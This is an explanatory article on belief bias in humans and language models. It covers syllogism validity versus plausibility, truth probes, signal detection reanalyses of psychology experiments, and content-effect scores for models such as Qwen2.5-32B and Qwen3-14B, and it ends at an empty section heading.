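# Belief bias in language models and what truth probes measure

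## Validity, truth, plausibility and likelihood

Belief bias is the tendency to let the plausibility of a conclusion affect judgements of whether the argument for it is valid. Someone with this bias accepts an invalid argument because its conclusion sounds right, or rejects a valid one because its conclusion sounds wrong. Psychologists have documented the bias in people for decades, and researchers have more recently found it in large language models. Developers want to check these models' reasoning automatically, but a check with the same bias will let invalid reasoning through when the conclusion is believable.

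Validity is a property of an argument, truth and plausibility are properties of a single statement, and likelihood is a property of a piece of text. Most of the confusion between them arises because they usually occur together.

### Arguments and statements

An argument offers one or more premises in support of a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion cannot be false when all the premises are true. The premises do not actually have to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument whose premises and conclusion are all false: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold can travel in time, so all toasters can travel in time. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, so its conclusion must also be true.

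A true conclusion does not show that an argument is valid. The same entry gives the example that all popes reside at the Vatican, John Paul II resides at the Vatican, and therefore John Paul II is a pope. The premises and conclusion were all true during his papacy, but the argument is invalid because the premises would also hold for a Swiss Guard who lives at the Vatican and is not a pope.

Most logicians hold that an argument's validity depends only on its form, which is what remains after letters replace the words for particular things and properties. Yet some everyday inferences seem valid even though their surface form does not guarantee the conclusion. For example, "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" has the form "x is F, so x is not G". Adding the premise that no bachelor is married makes the argument formally valid. Ordinary reasoning often leaves such premises unstated, and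 anyone who judges it has to decide which ones to grant. Using knowledge of the world to do this is legitimate, but it makes the illegitimate influence of that knowledge harder to isolate. This is a good reason to study belief bias on short arguments that state every premise.

A statement is true if things are as it describes them, and plausible if it fits what is known about the world. Plausibility comes in degrees and can mislead. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" fits much of what people know about the country, but it is false. Psychologists usually call plausibility "believability". Most studies of language models reduce it to truth or falsity. For example, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) counts a conclusion as plausible exactly when it is true. This makes scoring easy, but the paper's data cannot be used to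 distinguish a model's response to truth from its response to what most people believe.

### Four syllogisms

The standard material for this research is the syllogism, an argument with two premises, a conclusion and three terms. The middle term appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Every statement takes one of four forms: "All S are P", "No S are P", "Some S are P" or "Some S are not P". Three statements with four possible forms each give 64 combinations, and the terms can be arranged in four ways, so there are 256 possible syllogisms. *Categorical Syllogisms Revisited* (2024), a review of how language models handle them, counts 24 as valid.

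Validity and plausibility can combine in four ways:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All mammals are animals. All whales are mammals. So all whales are animals. | All mammals can walk. All whales are mammals. So all whales can walk. |
| **Invalid** | All flowers need water. All roses need water. So all roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. All mice need oxygen. So all mice are insects. |

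Both arguments about whales have the form "All M are P; all S are M; so all S are P". This form is valid whatever the letters stand for, because if everything in S is in M and everything in M is in P, then everything in S is in P. The conclusion that whales can walk is false, and so is the premise that all mammals can walk. A valid argument with a false conclusion always has at least one false premise, since true premises would make the conclusion true. This makes experiments harder to interpret, because someone who rejects the argument about walking whales may be objecting to the premise and not to the inference.

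The arguments about roses and mice have the form "All P are M; all S are M; so all S are P". A form is invalid if it has a counterexample, which is an argument of that form with true premises and a false conclusion. Aristotle used this method, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* describes. The argument about mice is a counterexample, because mice and insects do need oxygen, but mice are not insects. The argument about roses has the same form, so its premises do not establish its conclusion either. We can also show this directly by supposing that roses were a kind of moss. Roses and flowers would still need water, but no rose would be a flower.

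An item is congruent when its validity and plausibility agree, as in the examples about whales being animals and mice being insects. Items where they disagree, such as the examples about walking whales and roses, are called conflict items. Someone who judges validity only by whether the conclusion is plausible will get every congruent item right and every conflict item wrong.

### Classes without members

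Some syllogisms are valid only if "All S are P" is taken to imply that at least one S exists, an assumption logicians call existential import. Bertolazzi and colleagues give this example of a valid syllogism with an implausible conclusion: "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats." The premises imply that any canine is both a cat and a dog, but the conclusion follows only if there is at least one canine.

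Traditional logicians, following Aristotle, accept the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) gives the form its medieval name, Darapti, and points out that it is valid with existential import and invalid without it. Modern textbooks write "Every S is P" as

∀x (Sx → Px),

which reads "for anything at all, if it is an S, then it is a P". With no S in existence, this holds automatically. Had there been no canines, both premises would be true in this empty sense, and nothing in them would make any dog a cat. An added premise that canines exist (∃x Sx) makes the argument valid again. Neither convention is a mistake. According to the Stanford entry, most English speakers do take "Every S is P" to require that there be some S, while scientists often generalise about things that may turn out not to exist.

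The convention changes the gold labels, the answers that a dataset's makers treat as correct. Nine of the 24 valid forms need existential import, and *Categorical Syllogisms Revisited* found that nearly all earlier datasets assumed it without saying so. Bertolazzi and colleagues do state it. A theorem prover given only their two premises about canines, in the modern notation, would report that the conclusion does not follow.

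A model's score can depend heavily on which standard of validity is used. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge conclusions to follow in 9,600 English and Chinese syllogisms, built from the 24 forms that are valid in traditional logic. Only 15 of those forms are also valid in modern logic. OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted every instance of those 15 and rejected every instance of the other nine, so it was 100% correct by the modern standard and 62.5% correct (15 out of 24) by the traditional one. A tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the opposite scores on the English items because it accepted everything. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did not apply one standard consistently. It accepted about 63% of the English items in one half of the set and 98% in the other, where the halves differ in whether the class in the subject of the conclusion has any members.

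Such disputes also have sources other than existential import. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková et al., 2026) describes an entry to a competition on syllogisms and content effects. A small language model translated each statement into first-order logic, and the theorem prover Prover9 decided whether the conclusion followed. The organisers confirmed that their labels assumed existential import, and the team built that assumption into the system. The system still made ten errors on the 191 test items. The team traced six of them to differences between kinds of logic and four to bad translations. One disputed argument in their analysis has the premises that no birds are fish and that every bird is an animal, and the conclusion that some animals are birds. The conclusion follows if birds exist, but the dataset labels the argument invalid because "birds" occurs in all three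 statements, so it is not a proper syllogism.

The canines example is awkward for the study of belief bias because the answer "invalid" does not show whether a model rejected the argument for its absurd conclusion or applied modern logic correctly. Experimenters can avoid the problem by stating the convention in the prompt or by leaving out the nine forms that depend on it.

### Likelihood

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the text. Because no probability exceeds 1, extending a text can never raise its likelihood, even when the added words correct an error. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) uses separate symbols for the expected frequency of a sentence in a body of text and the probability that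 the sentence is true.

Likelihood needs to be separated from truth because some false statements are common in text and some true ones are rare. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example "Pigs fly", which may occur often in training text without being correct. "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" is true, since *nariz* means nose, but hardly anyone has ever had a reason to write it. That example comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which also reports correlations between a statement's truth and its log probability in the model LLaMA-2-70B. The correlation was 0.85 for statements that a city is in a certain country and 0.95 for statements about the meaning of Spanish words. With the word "not" inserted, the correlations became −0.63 and −0.89. This is because the model can give a false completion the highest probability,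 as it does with "France" among countries after "The city of Paris is not in".

*TruthfulQA* (2021), which tests whether language models repeat human misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training text. The paper argued that making models larger would not be enough to solve the problem, because a model that imitates the text better also reproduces its errors.

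Likelihood also differs from plausibility. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of "a person breathing", which is more plausible than "a person dying" but less often written about. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tests the difference on pairs of sentences, one describing an odd event and the other an impossible one. In one pair, an explorer gives a car a parking ticket, which is conceivable, and a brake does the same, which is impossible, but only the word "brake" is related to cars. On pairs of this kind, every model tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Smaller models often did better than larger ones. The experiment compared sentence probabilities in models without chat training, so it does not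 show that a chatbot would say brakes can issue parking tickets.

### Looking inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. These numbers are the model's activations, and each list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

A direction is a vector in that space along which some property increases. The simplest way to find a truth direction is to average the activations for many true statements and subtract the average for many false ones.

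A linear probe uses a direction to detect a property in a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adds up the products. A truth probe is a linear probe trained on true and false statements, and a high total counts as "true".

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to see whether its answer changes. A change shows that the direction can influence the answer, which a probe's accuracy alone does not establish. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered best in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

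AUROC is the usual measure of a probe's success. For a truth probe, it is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones.

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Developers have trained some newer models, often called reasoning or "thinking" models, to write long ones. A second model can judge this text, and a probe can score the activations that produced it.

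When such a judge approves a piece of reasoning, or a probe gives it a high score, the result could reflect validity, truth, plausibility or likelihood. The argument that whales are animals cannot show which, because it is valid and sound and its conclusion is true, plausible and likely as text. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes, concludes that only cases in which the candidate properties do not coincide can establish what a probe measures. The arguments about walking whales and roses separate validity from plausibility, since a detector of validity should pass the first and fail the second, and a detector of plausible conclusions should do the reverse.

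## Belief bias in human reasoning

Psychologists had reported belief bias since the 1920s, but many early studies used badly worded problems or lacked tests of statistical significance. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reported three more careful experiments, which produced the data that later theories try to explain.

### Three experiments on logic and belief

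In Experiment 1, each of 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic judged four syllogisms, one for every combination of validity and plausibility. All the syllogisms had premises of the form "No A are B" and "Some C are B", which imply that some C are not A, but not that some A are not C. The researchers could make either conclusion sound true or false by choosing what A and C stood for.

Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, since the cheap ones cannot be, so this argument is valid even though its conclusion is implausible. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is plausible, but the argument for it is invalid, because the premises could be true even if cigarettes were the only addictive things. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises gives the two congruent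 items, in which the valid argument has the plausible conclusion and the invalid argument has the implausible one.

Participants read the premises in passages of about 80 words on topics such as police dogs and smoking. They had instructions to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. According to an earlier theory, apparent belief bias came from people reading premises backwards, for example taking "All A are B" to mean that all B are A. This could not cause errors here, because the premises "No A are B" and "Some C are B" mean the same when reversed.

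The table gives the percentage of conclusions that participants accepted.

| | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid, plausible** | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| **Valid, implausible** | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| **Invalid, plausible** | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| **Invalid, implausible** | 8 | 13 | 6 |

The figures that later papers usually quote (92%, 46% and 8%) come from Experiment 1, the smallest of the three. Logic had an effect, as participants accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones (69% against 50%). Belief did too, as they accepted plausible conclusions more often than implausible ones (92% against 27%). Logic and belief also interacted. Validity made no difference when the conclusion was plausible, but it raised acceptance of implausible conclusions from 8% to 46%.

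Experiment 2 showed that neither the passages nor the request to explain answers caused the pattern. One group saw only the premises, another gave no explanations, and both responded like the other groups. The instructions in Experiment 3 put more stress on logical necessity, but participants still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. The interaction was weaker and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067). All three experiments used students at one college and a narrow set of syllogisms, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people or other syllogisms.

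Participants who rejected the valid arguments with implausible conclusions may have been objecting to a false premise. Evans and colleagues checked this by recording some participants as they thought aloud. On these arguments, people who worked from the premises to the conclusion accepted the conclusion 70% of the time, compared with 30% for people who mentioned only the conclusion. The bias was strongest in people who did not mention the premises, so false premises seem to explain little of it.

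### Explanations of the interaction

People may accept a plausible conclusion without analysis and check the logic only when a conclusion seems wrong. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this the selective scrutiny account in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. It predicts that validity makes no difference when the conclusion is plausible. That was true in Experiment 1, but in Experiments 2 and 3 participants accepted plausible conclusions 20 and 24 percentage points more often when the argument was valid. The account also predicts that people who start from the conclusion will go on to the premises much more often when the conclusion is implausible. But the share of thinking-aloud records showing this pattern rose only from 27% for plausible conclusions to 31% for implausible ones.

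According to the misinterpreted necessity account, as described by Brand, Riesterer and Ragni (2021) in *Unifying Models for Belief and Syllogistic Reasoning*, a reasoner accepts a conclusion that the premises establish, rejects one that they contradict, and relies on belief when they do neither. This explains why so many people accept that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which the premises allow but do not prove. It does not explain why belief would affect valid arguments, yet plausibility raised their acceptance by 24 to 46 points in the three experiments.

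According to mental models theory, which Brand and colleagues also describe, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and draw a conclusion from it. They then look for a counterexample, another situation in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false. They may search harder when the conclusion is implausible. Since only invalid arguments have counterexamples, a harder search should help people reject invalid arguments with implausible conclusions but should not make them reject valid ones. This account therefore also needs another assumption to explain the effect of belief on valid arguments.

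Dual-process theory divides thinking into Type 1 processes, which are fast and automatic, and Type 2 processes, which are slow and rely on working memory. In its "default-interventionist" version, Type 1 processes supply an answer based on belief, which stands unless the person makes the effort to replace it with a logical one. *The logic-bias effect* (Howarth, Handley and Walsh, 2015) reviews the evidence on this account. Consistent with it, belief bias tends to grow when people have little time or must do another demanding task at once, and people of higher cognitive ability resist it better. Other results fit less well, since time pressure made no difference on simple problems and belief bias does not consistently correlate with measures of cognitive capacity.

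### When logic disturbs judgements of plausibility

If belief supplies the default answer, people should be able to judge believability quickly and without interference from logic. *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction* (Handley, Newstead and Trippas, 2011) tested this in five experiments. Participants judged either whether a conclusion followed or whether it was believable. An argument's validity affected judgements of believability more than believability affected judgements of validity. In the later experiments, judgements of believability also took longer than judgements of validity.

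Howarth and colleagues found the same asymmetry in three experiments. One of their problems stated that if it is raining then the street is dry, and that it is raining. The conclusion "The street is dry" is valid but not believable. Participants judged believability less accurately than validity overall, and conflict between logic and belief harmed judgements of believability more. Some participants said random digits aloud, one every second, while they answered. This impaired both kinds of judgement, so judging believability seems to take effort too. When participants made each kind of judgement in a separate block, however, the digit task harmed judgements of validity more.

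These results favour a model in which logical and belief-based processing start together and compete. The faster process prompts an answer, which the person may then have to suppress. Trippas, Thompson and Handley also report evidence for this model in *When fast logic meets slow belief* (2016). Logic can be the faster process, at least for some people. Thompson and colleagues (2018) found that when belief conflicted with logic or statistics, people with high cognitive capacity did better at judging by logic or statistics than by belief, even under a strict deadline.

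Howarth and colleagues' materials allow another explanation. Their conflict problems began with a false statement, such as the one about rain and dry streets, while the other problems began with a true one. Setting aside the false statement could slow people down and cause errors even if they drew no logical inference from it. Still, the effect shows that judgements of plausibility don't depend only on what people believe, and researchers have since found that logic and plausibility also influence each other inside language models.

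### Discriminability and criterion

Most explanations of the interaction between validity and believability assume that people are better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion is implausible. The evidence is that the difference in acceptance rates between valid and invalid arguments is larger for such conclusions. Under signal detection theory, a statistical model of yes-or-no decisions, this difference can grow even if people reason equally well in both cases.

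In this model, every argument gives the reasoner some impression of strength, x. The value of x varies between arguments but is higher on average for valid ones. In the simplest version, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for invalid arguments and at d′ ("d prime") for valid ones. The reasoner says "valid" whenever x exceeds a criterion, c.

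The distance d′ measures discriminability, which is how well the reasoner tells valid arguments from invalid ones. The criterion measures how much strength the reasoner demands before saying "valid", so a low criterion means a readiness to accept. The hit rate H is the proportion of valid arguments that the reasoner accepts, and the false alarm rate F is the proportion of invalid ones. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

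H = Φ(d′ − c) and F = Φ(−c).

Solving for the two unknowns gives

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) and c = −Φ⁻¹(F).

In an experiment reported in *The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014), participants accepted 86% of valid arguments and 61% of invalid ones when the conclusions were plausible, a gap of 25 percentage points. When the conclusions were implausible, they accepted 68% and 32%, a gap of 36 points. The formulas give fairly close d′ values, 0.80 for plausible conclusions and 0.94 for implausible ones, although the wider gap suggests better reasoning about implausible conclusions. The criterion rises from −0.28 for plausible conclusions to 0.47 for implausible ones.

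If d′ were 0.87 for both plausible and implausible conclusions and only the criterion moved, the gap between acceptance of valid and invalid arguments would still be about 26 points for plausible conclusions and 34 for implausible ones. The gap is smaller for plausible conclusions because acceptance of valid arguments is already close to its ceiling, so a lower criterion adds more false alarms than hits. Most of the apparent difference in reasoning can therefore come from a difference in willingness to say "valid".

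### Does belief move only the criterion?

Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that belief bias is just a shift of criterion. Acceptance rates alone cannot settle this, because the formulas for d′ assume that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in strength. Their example is Experiment 2 of Evans and colleagues, where the formulas give a d′ of 0.67 for plausible conclusions and 1.43 for implausible ones. This suggests that people distinguish valid from invalid arguments much better when the conclusion is implausible. But a criterion shift alone would fit the same four acceptance rates if the strength of valid arguments had about twice the standard deviation of the strength of invalid ones.

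Dube and colleagues therefore asked participants to rate their confidence. Each confidence level serves as a separate criterion, so the ratings give several pairs of H and F for each condition. Plotting H against F gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. Changing the criterion moves a point along the curve, while changing discriminability moves it to a different curve. The points for plausible and implausible conclusions lay on the same curve. That curve was bent, but the older practice of comparing gaps in acceptance makes sense only if the curve is straight.

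Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the curve is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most experiments. In their reanalysis, an older model with a few distinct mental states fitted the data better than a model with graded strength. They concluded that belief bias is more than a criterion shift and that the misinterpreted necessity account could still be right.

They also raised a problem that Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, explain in detail. Suppose that a plausible conclusion makes every argument for it seem stronger by an amount b, whether or not the argument is valid. Then

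H = Φ(d′ + b − c) and F = Φ(b − c).

The answers depend only on c − b, so raising b has the same effect as lowering c. People who find plausible arguments more convincing will therefore answer exactly like people who hold those arguments to a lower standard.

Stephens and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by showing one group only plausible conclusions and another group only implausible ones. They reasoned that each group would set its criterion to suit the arguments it saw, so a change in perceived strength would no longer affect the answers. The bias persisted, with the plausible group accepting 82% of valid and 58% of invalid arguments, and the implausible group accepting 75% and 34%. The researchers took this as support for a shift of criterion. But their reasoning assumes that participants fully adjust their criterion to the experiment. If people keep a fixed criterion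 from everyday life, a change in perceived strength would produce the same result.

In 2018 Trippas and colleagues pooled 22 studies with confidence ratings from 993 people. Using a model that allowed for differences between people and between syllogisms, they found that people told valid from invalid syllogisms equally well overall whether the conclusions were plausible or implausible. This supports Dube and colleagues on the main point, although the model cannot distinguish a lower criterion for accepting plausible conclusions from a tendency to perceive the arguments for them as stronger.

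People differed in ways the overall result doesn't show. In one of the studies, 182 participants had also taken a three-problem test of whether they think past an obvious wrong answer. Those who solved at least one problem had a d′ of 1.38 for implausible conclusions and 0.91 for plausible ones. Those who solved none had values of 0.49 and 0.55. Selective scrutiny, or a harder search for counterexamples, may therefore describe only reflective people.

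The effect of belief also depends on the task. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that plausibility affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes experiments in which participants saw two syllogisms and chose the valid one, so a general tendency to answer "valid" could not affect the result. Belief had no effect when both syllogisms were fully visible. When participants could view only one set of premises at a time, they judged implausible conclusions more accurately.

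The dispute also affects how to read a common measure of belief bias, the difference in accuracy between congruent and conflict items. In work on language models this is the content effect score (CE), where 0 means no bias and 1 means that plausibility decides everything. Rotello and Heit show with simple algebra what the difference consists of. With equal numbers of each kind of item, and with P for plausible and I for implausible conclusions,

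CE = ½(H_P + F_P) − ½(H_I + F_I).

The belief-bias score is the acceptance rate for plausible conclusions minus the rate for implausible ones. The three experiments by Evans and colleagues give scores of 0.65, 0.39 and about 0.5. The score measures the effect of belief correctly, but it doesn't measure how well people distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. Rotello and Heit illustrate this with abstract syllogisms, whose content was neither plausible nor implausible. One group of participants was told that 85% of the arguments were valid, and another that 15% were. Treating the first group's items as "plausible" and the second group's as "implausible" gives 74% accuracy on "congruent" items and 44% on "conflict" items. The difference comes entirely from what the groups expected.

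### When using prior belief is rational

Outside the laboratory, premises are rarely certain, and what someone already knows about a conclusion is evidence about the premises. Probabilistic theories of reasoning allow for this by using coherence as their standard, meaning that a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, the conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as probable as all its premises being true. Someone who gives the conclusion "all whales can walk" a probability of 1% is therefore right to doubt the premises, and must give a probability of at most 1% to both being true.

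Coherence also limits how much people can doubt a conclusion, given their confidence in the premises. Suppose the street gets wet in 90% of cases when it rains, and the chance of rain is 80%. The probability of a wet street must then be at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and at most 0.92, since the street might also be wet in every case without rain. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, tested whether people respect such limits. For most of the arguments, people's answers were coherent more often than chance would predict, whether or not the premises were believable. When their answers were incoherent, people were most often underconfident about arguments with unbelievable premises. The researchers conclude that belief bias does not require two distinct reasoning processes.

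A shift of criterion can be rational as well. In the simplest signal detection model, a reasoner makes the fewest errors with the criterion

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) ln(p_invalid / p_valid),

where p_valid and p_invalid are the proportions of valid and invalid arguments. If arguments with plausible conclusions are more often valid in everyday life, a lower criterion for them will prevent errors. In the experiments by Evans and colleagues, exactly half of the arguments for plausible conclusions were valid, and the same was true of implausible ones. Plausibility therefore carried no information about validity, and a habit that might serve people well elsewhere misled them.

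Doubting the premises does not excuse the errors in those experiments either, since participants were told to assume that the premises were true. A probable conclusion also does not excuse accepting an invalid argument, such as the one about roses. Mistaking such an argument for a proof does the most harm when the conclusion is in doubt. Someone who accepts the argument because its conclusion already seemed likely, and then becomes more confident of the conclusion because of the argument, has counted their original belief twice.

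## Belief bias in the answers of language models

Psychologists' experiments on belief bias are easy to repeat with language models, because a syllogism and the question of whether its conclusion follows are already text. Researchers keep an argument's form the same, vary how plausible its conclusion is, and compare the model's answers. Most models tested have shown some belief bias, but the size of the bias ranges from almost zero to about the same as in people. The size also depends on how researchers measure it, and some published figures mix belief bias with a general preference for answering "valid" or "invalid".

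### Three tasks from psychology

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) compared models with people on three tasks. They wrote new problems, which could not have been in the models' training data, and gave them to both the models and the people. The revised version, published in a journal in 2024, covers five models: Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. These models are now old, but later studies still use much the same design.

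The easiest task was to complete a comparison. After "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", the choice was between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". The second follows, although it is false. People and models both did well, and plausibility made no statistically significant difference to either group's accuracy. But the models were less confident when the conclusion was implausible, as measured by how much more probability they gave to their chosen answer than to the other.

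On syllogisms, people and all five models were significantly more accurate on congruent items than on conflict items, mainly because they tended to accept plausible conclusions whether or not these followed. Validity affected the answers of people and three of the models more when the conclusion was implausible, the same interaction that Evans and colleagues had found. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 did not show this interaction, and their answers depended mostly on content. GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models accepted most valid arguments but also several invalid ones.

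The hardest task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards that could show the rule to be false. The correct choices are D and 7, since only a D without a 3 breaks the rule, but most people choose D and 3. People do much better with a familiar social rule, such as that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and cards labeled "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". This is a content effect but not belief bias in the strict sense, because there is no conclusion to believe or doubt.

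Realistic rules significantly improved the accuracy of people, Chinchilla, the large PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The improvement in the other two models fell just short of significance. People did no better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only on the realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people. People more often made the mistake of choosing the two cards named in the rule, while models more often chose a card to which the rule did not apply, such as F.

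Across the three tasks, content affected answers least where the logic was easiest. The models also resembled people on individual problems. Among syllogisms with the same combination of validity and plausibility, those that people got wrong more often were also harder for the models.

Lampinen and colleagues chose each model's answer by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, after correcting for how probable each answer was regardless of the question. Without this correction, several models called every syllogism valid, but the others still showed a content effect, so the correction did not create it. Including solved examples in the prompt improved accuracy slightly but did not remove the effect.

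### Multiple choice and propositional logic

A model that must label an argument "valid" or "invalid" may simply favour one of the two words. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) avoided this by asking models to pick a conclusion from several options. They report that models favoured plausible conclusions whether or not these followed from the premises, which a general preference for the word "valid" cannot explain.

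The effect also appears outside syllogisms. Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called CounterLogic and found content effects across various inference rules of propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "if", "and" and "or".

Language models make some errors on syllogisms for reasons other than belief bias. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, 2026) cites earlier findings that models make conversion errors, such as reading "All A are B" as "All B are A", and show atmosphere effects, in which they accept a conclusion because its wording resembles that of the premises. These errors can occur whatever the terms mean, so a study has to compare plausible and implausible conclusions across the same syllogistic forms to isolate belief bias.

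### Calculating the content effect score

Bertolazzi and colleagues made such a comparison with 1,280 syllogisms. They filled all 64 combinations of premises with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, so that each combination had a plausible conclusion as often as an implausible one. They tested ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of two of these models when they answered directly.

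| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid, plausible** | 100.00 | 97.33 |
| **Valid, implausible** | 60.92 | 60.92 |
| **Invalid, plausible** | 67.50 | 90.83 |
| **Invalid, implausible** | 98.04 | 97.06 |

The content effect score is the average of two differences. With A for accuracy, and with the four kinds of item as subscripts,

CE = ½[(A_valid,plausible − A_valid,implausible) + (A_invalid,implausible − A_invalid,plausible)].

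For Qwen2.5-32B, the first difference is 1.0000 − 0.6092 = 0.39 and the second is 0.9804 − 0.6750 = 0.31, so a plausible conclusion raised the model's acceptance of valid arguments by 39 percentage points and of invalid ones by 31. The mean of the two differences is 0.348. People scored between 0.39 and 0.65 in the experiments of Evans and colleagues, so the model was slightly less biased than the students in Plymouth, although it was tested on different syllogisms.

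Qwen3-14B had a CE of 0.213, and its bias took a different form. Plausibility changed its acceptance rate by 36 points for valid arguments but by only 6 for invalid ones. It rarely accepted invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, but it rejected almost two in five valid arguments with implausible conclusions. Both models' scores fell when they reasoned in writing before answering.

Little of the difference can come from the models applying modern logic, without existential import, and rejecting these valid arguments on that basis. The dataset uses the same forms with plausible conclusions, and Qwen2.5-32B accepted all the valid arguments that had them. As in the experiments with people, it is harder to rule out that the models rejected arguments because their premises were false.

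### Is the bias a shift of criterion?

The signal detection formulas can separate discriminability from criterion in models, as they do in people. Bertolazzi and colleagues do not calculate these two measures, but their published percentages are enough to do so.

When the conclusion was plausible, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument and 32.5% of invalid ones, so its hit rate H was 1 and its false alarm rate F was 0.325. A hit rate of exactly 1 would make d′ infinite, so the usual correction counts half an error. The test set has 384 items, and groups of 75, 87, 120 and 102 (in the order of the table) fit the percentages. Half an error among 75 items gives H = 0.9933, and then

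d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.9933) − Φ⁻¹(0.325) = 2.48 + 0.45 = 2.93.

For implausible conclusions, H = 0.6092 and F = 0.0196, so

d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.6092) − Φ⁻¹(0.0196) = 0.28 + 2.06 = 2.34.

The criterion c is 0.45 for plausible conclusions and 2.06 for implausible ones. These values are easier to interpret relative to d′/2, the neutral setting at which a reasoner accepts invalid arguments and rejects valid ones at the same rate.

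| | d′ | Criterion relative to neutral (c − d′/2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-32B, plausible** | 2.93 | −1.01 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B, implausible** | 2.34 | +0.89 |
| **Qwen3-14B, plausible** | 3.26 | −0.30 |
| **Qwen3-14B, implausible** | 2.17 | +0.81 |

Qwen2.5-32B answered "valid" far too often when the conclusion was plausible and far too rarely when it was not. This shift in criterion accounts for practically all of its CE. If d′ had been 2.63 for both kinds of conclusion and only the criterion had moved, CE would still have been 0.35. The drop in d′ is no larger than its standard error of about 0.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

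Qwen3-14B's criterion shifted less, and its d′ fell by 1.1, about two and a half standard errors, so it seems to have been worse at recognising validity when the conclusion was implausible. Classic explanations of belief bias in people assume the opposite, that people reason better about implausible conclusions.

These figures are rough. They assume that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in strength. A single pair of H and F cannot test this, but confidence ratings could, and a model's probability for the answer "valid" could serve as such a rating. The d′ of 2.93 also depends on the correction for the group without errors. One actual error among the 75 items would have lowered d′ to about 2.7. The standard errors treat the items as independent, although all of them draw on the same ten sets of terms. As with people, an apparent shift of criterion could also mean that arguments for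 plausible conclusions seem stronger.

### Possible causes

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways a model could acquire belief bias. It might copy people's faulty inferences in its training text. Or it might learn, as people perhaps do, that relying on content usually works, since most text describes believable situations and a model that assigns them higher probability will predict the next word better.

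Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture more specifically that, because most valid arguments people write down are also sound, a model sees few valid arguments with false premises and may learn to treat validity and truth as much the same thing. This would fit Qwen3-14B's weak performance on valid arguments with implausible conclusions. A model's answers alone are not enough to choose among these explanations. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing the training data and measuring what happens to the bias.

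### Preferring one answer

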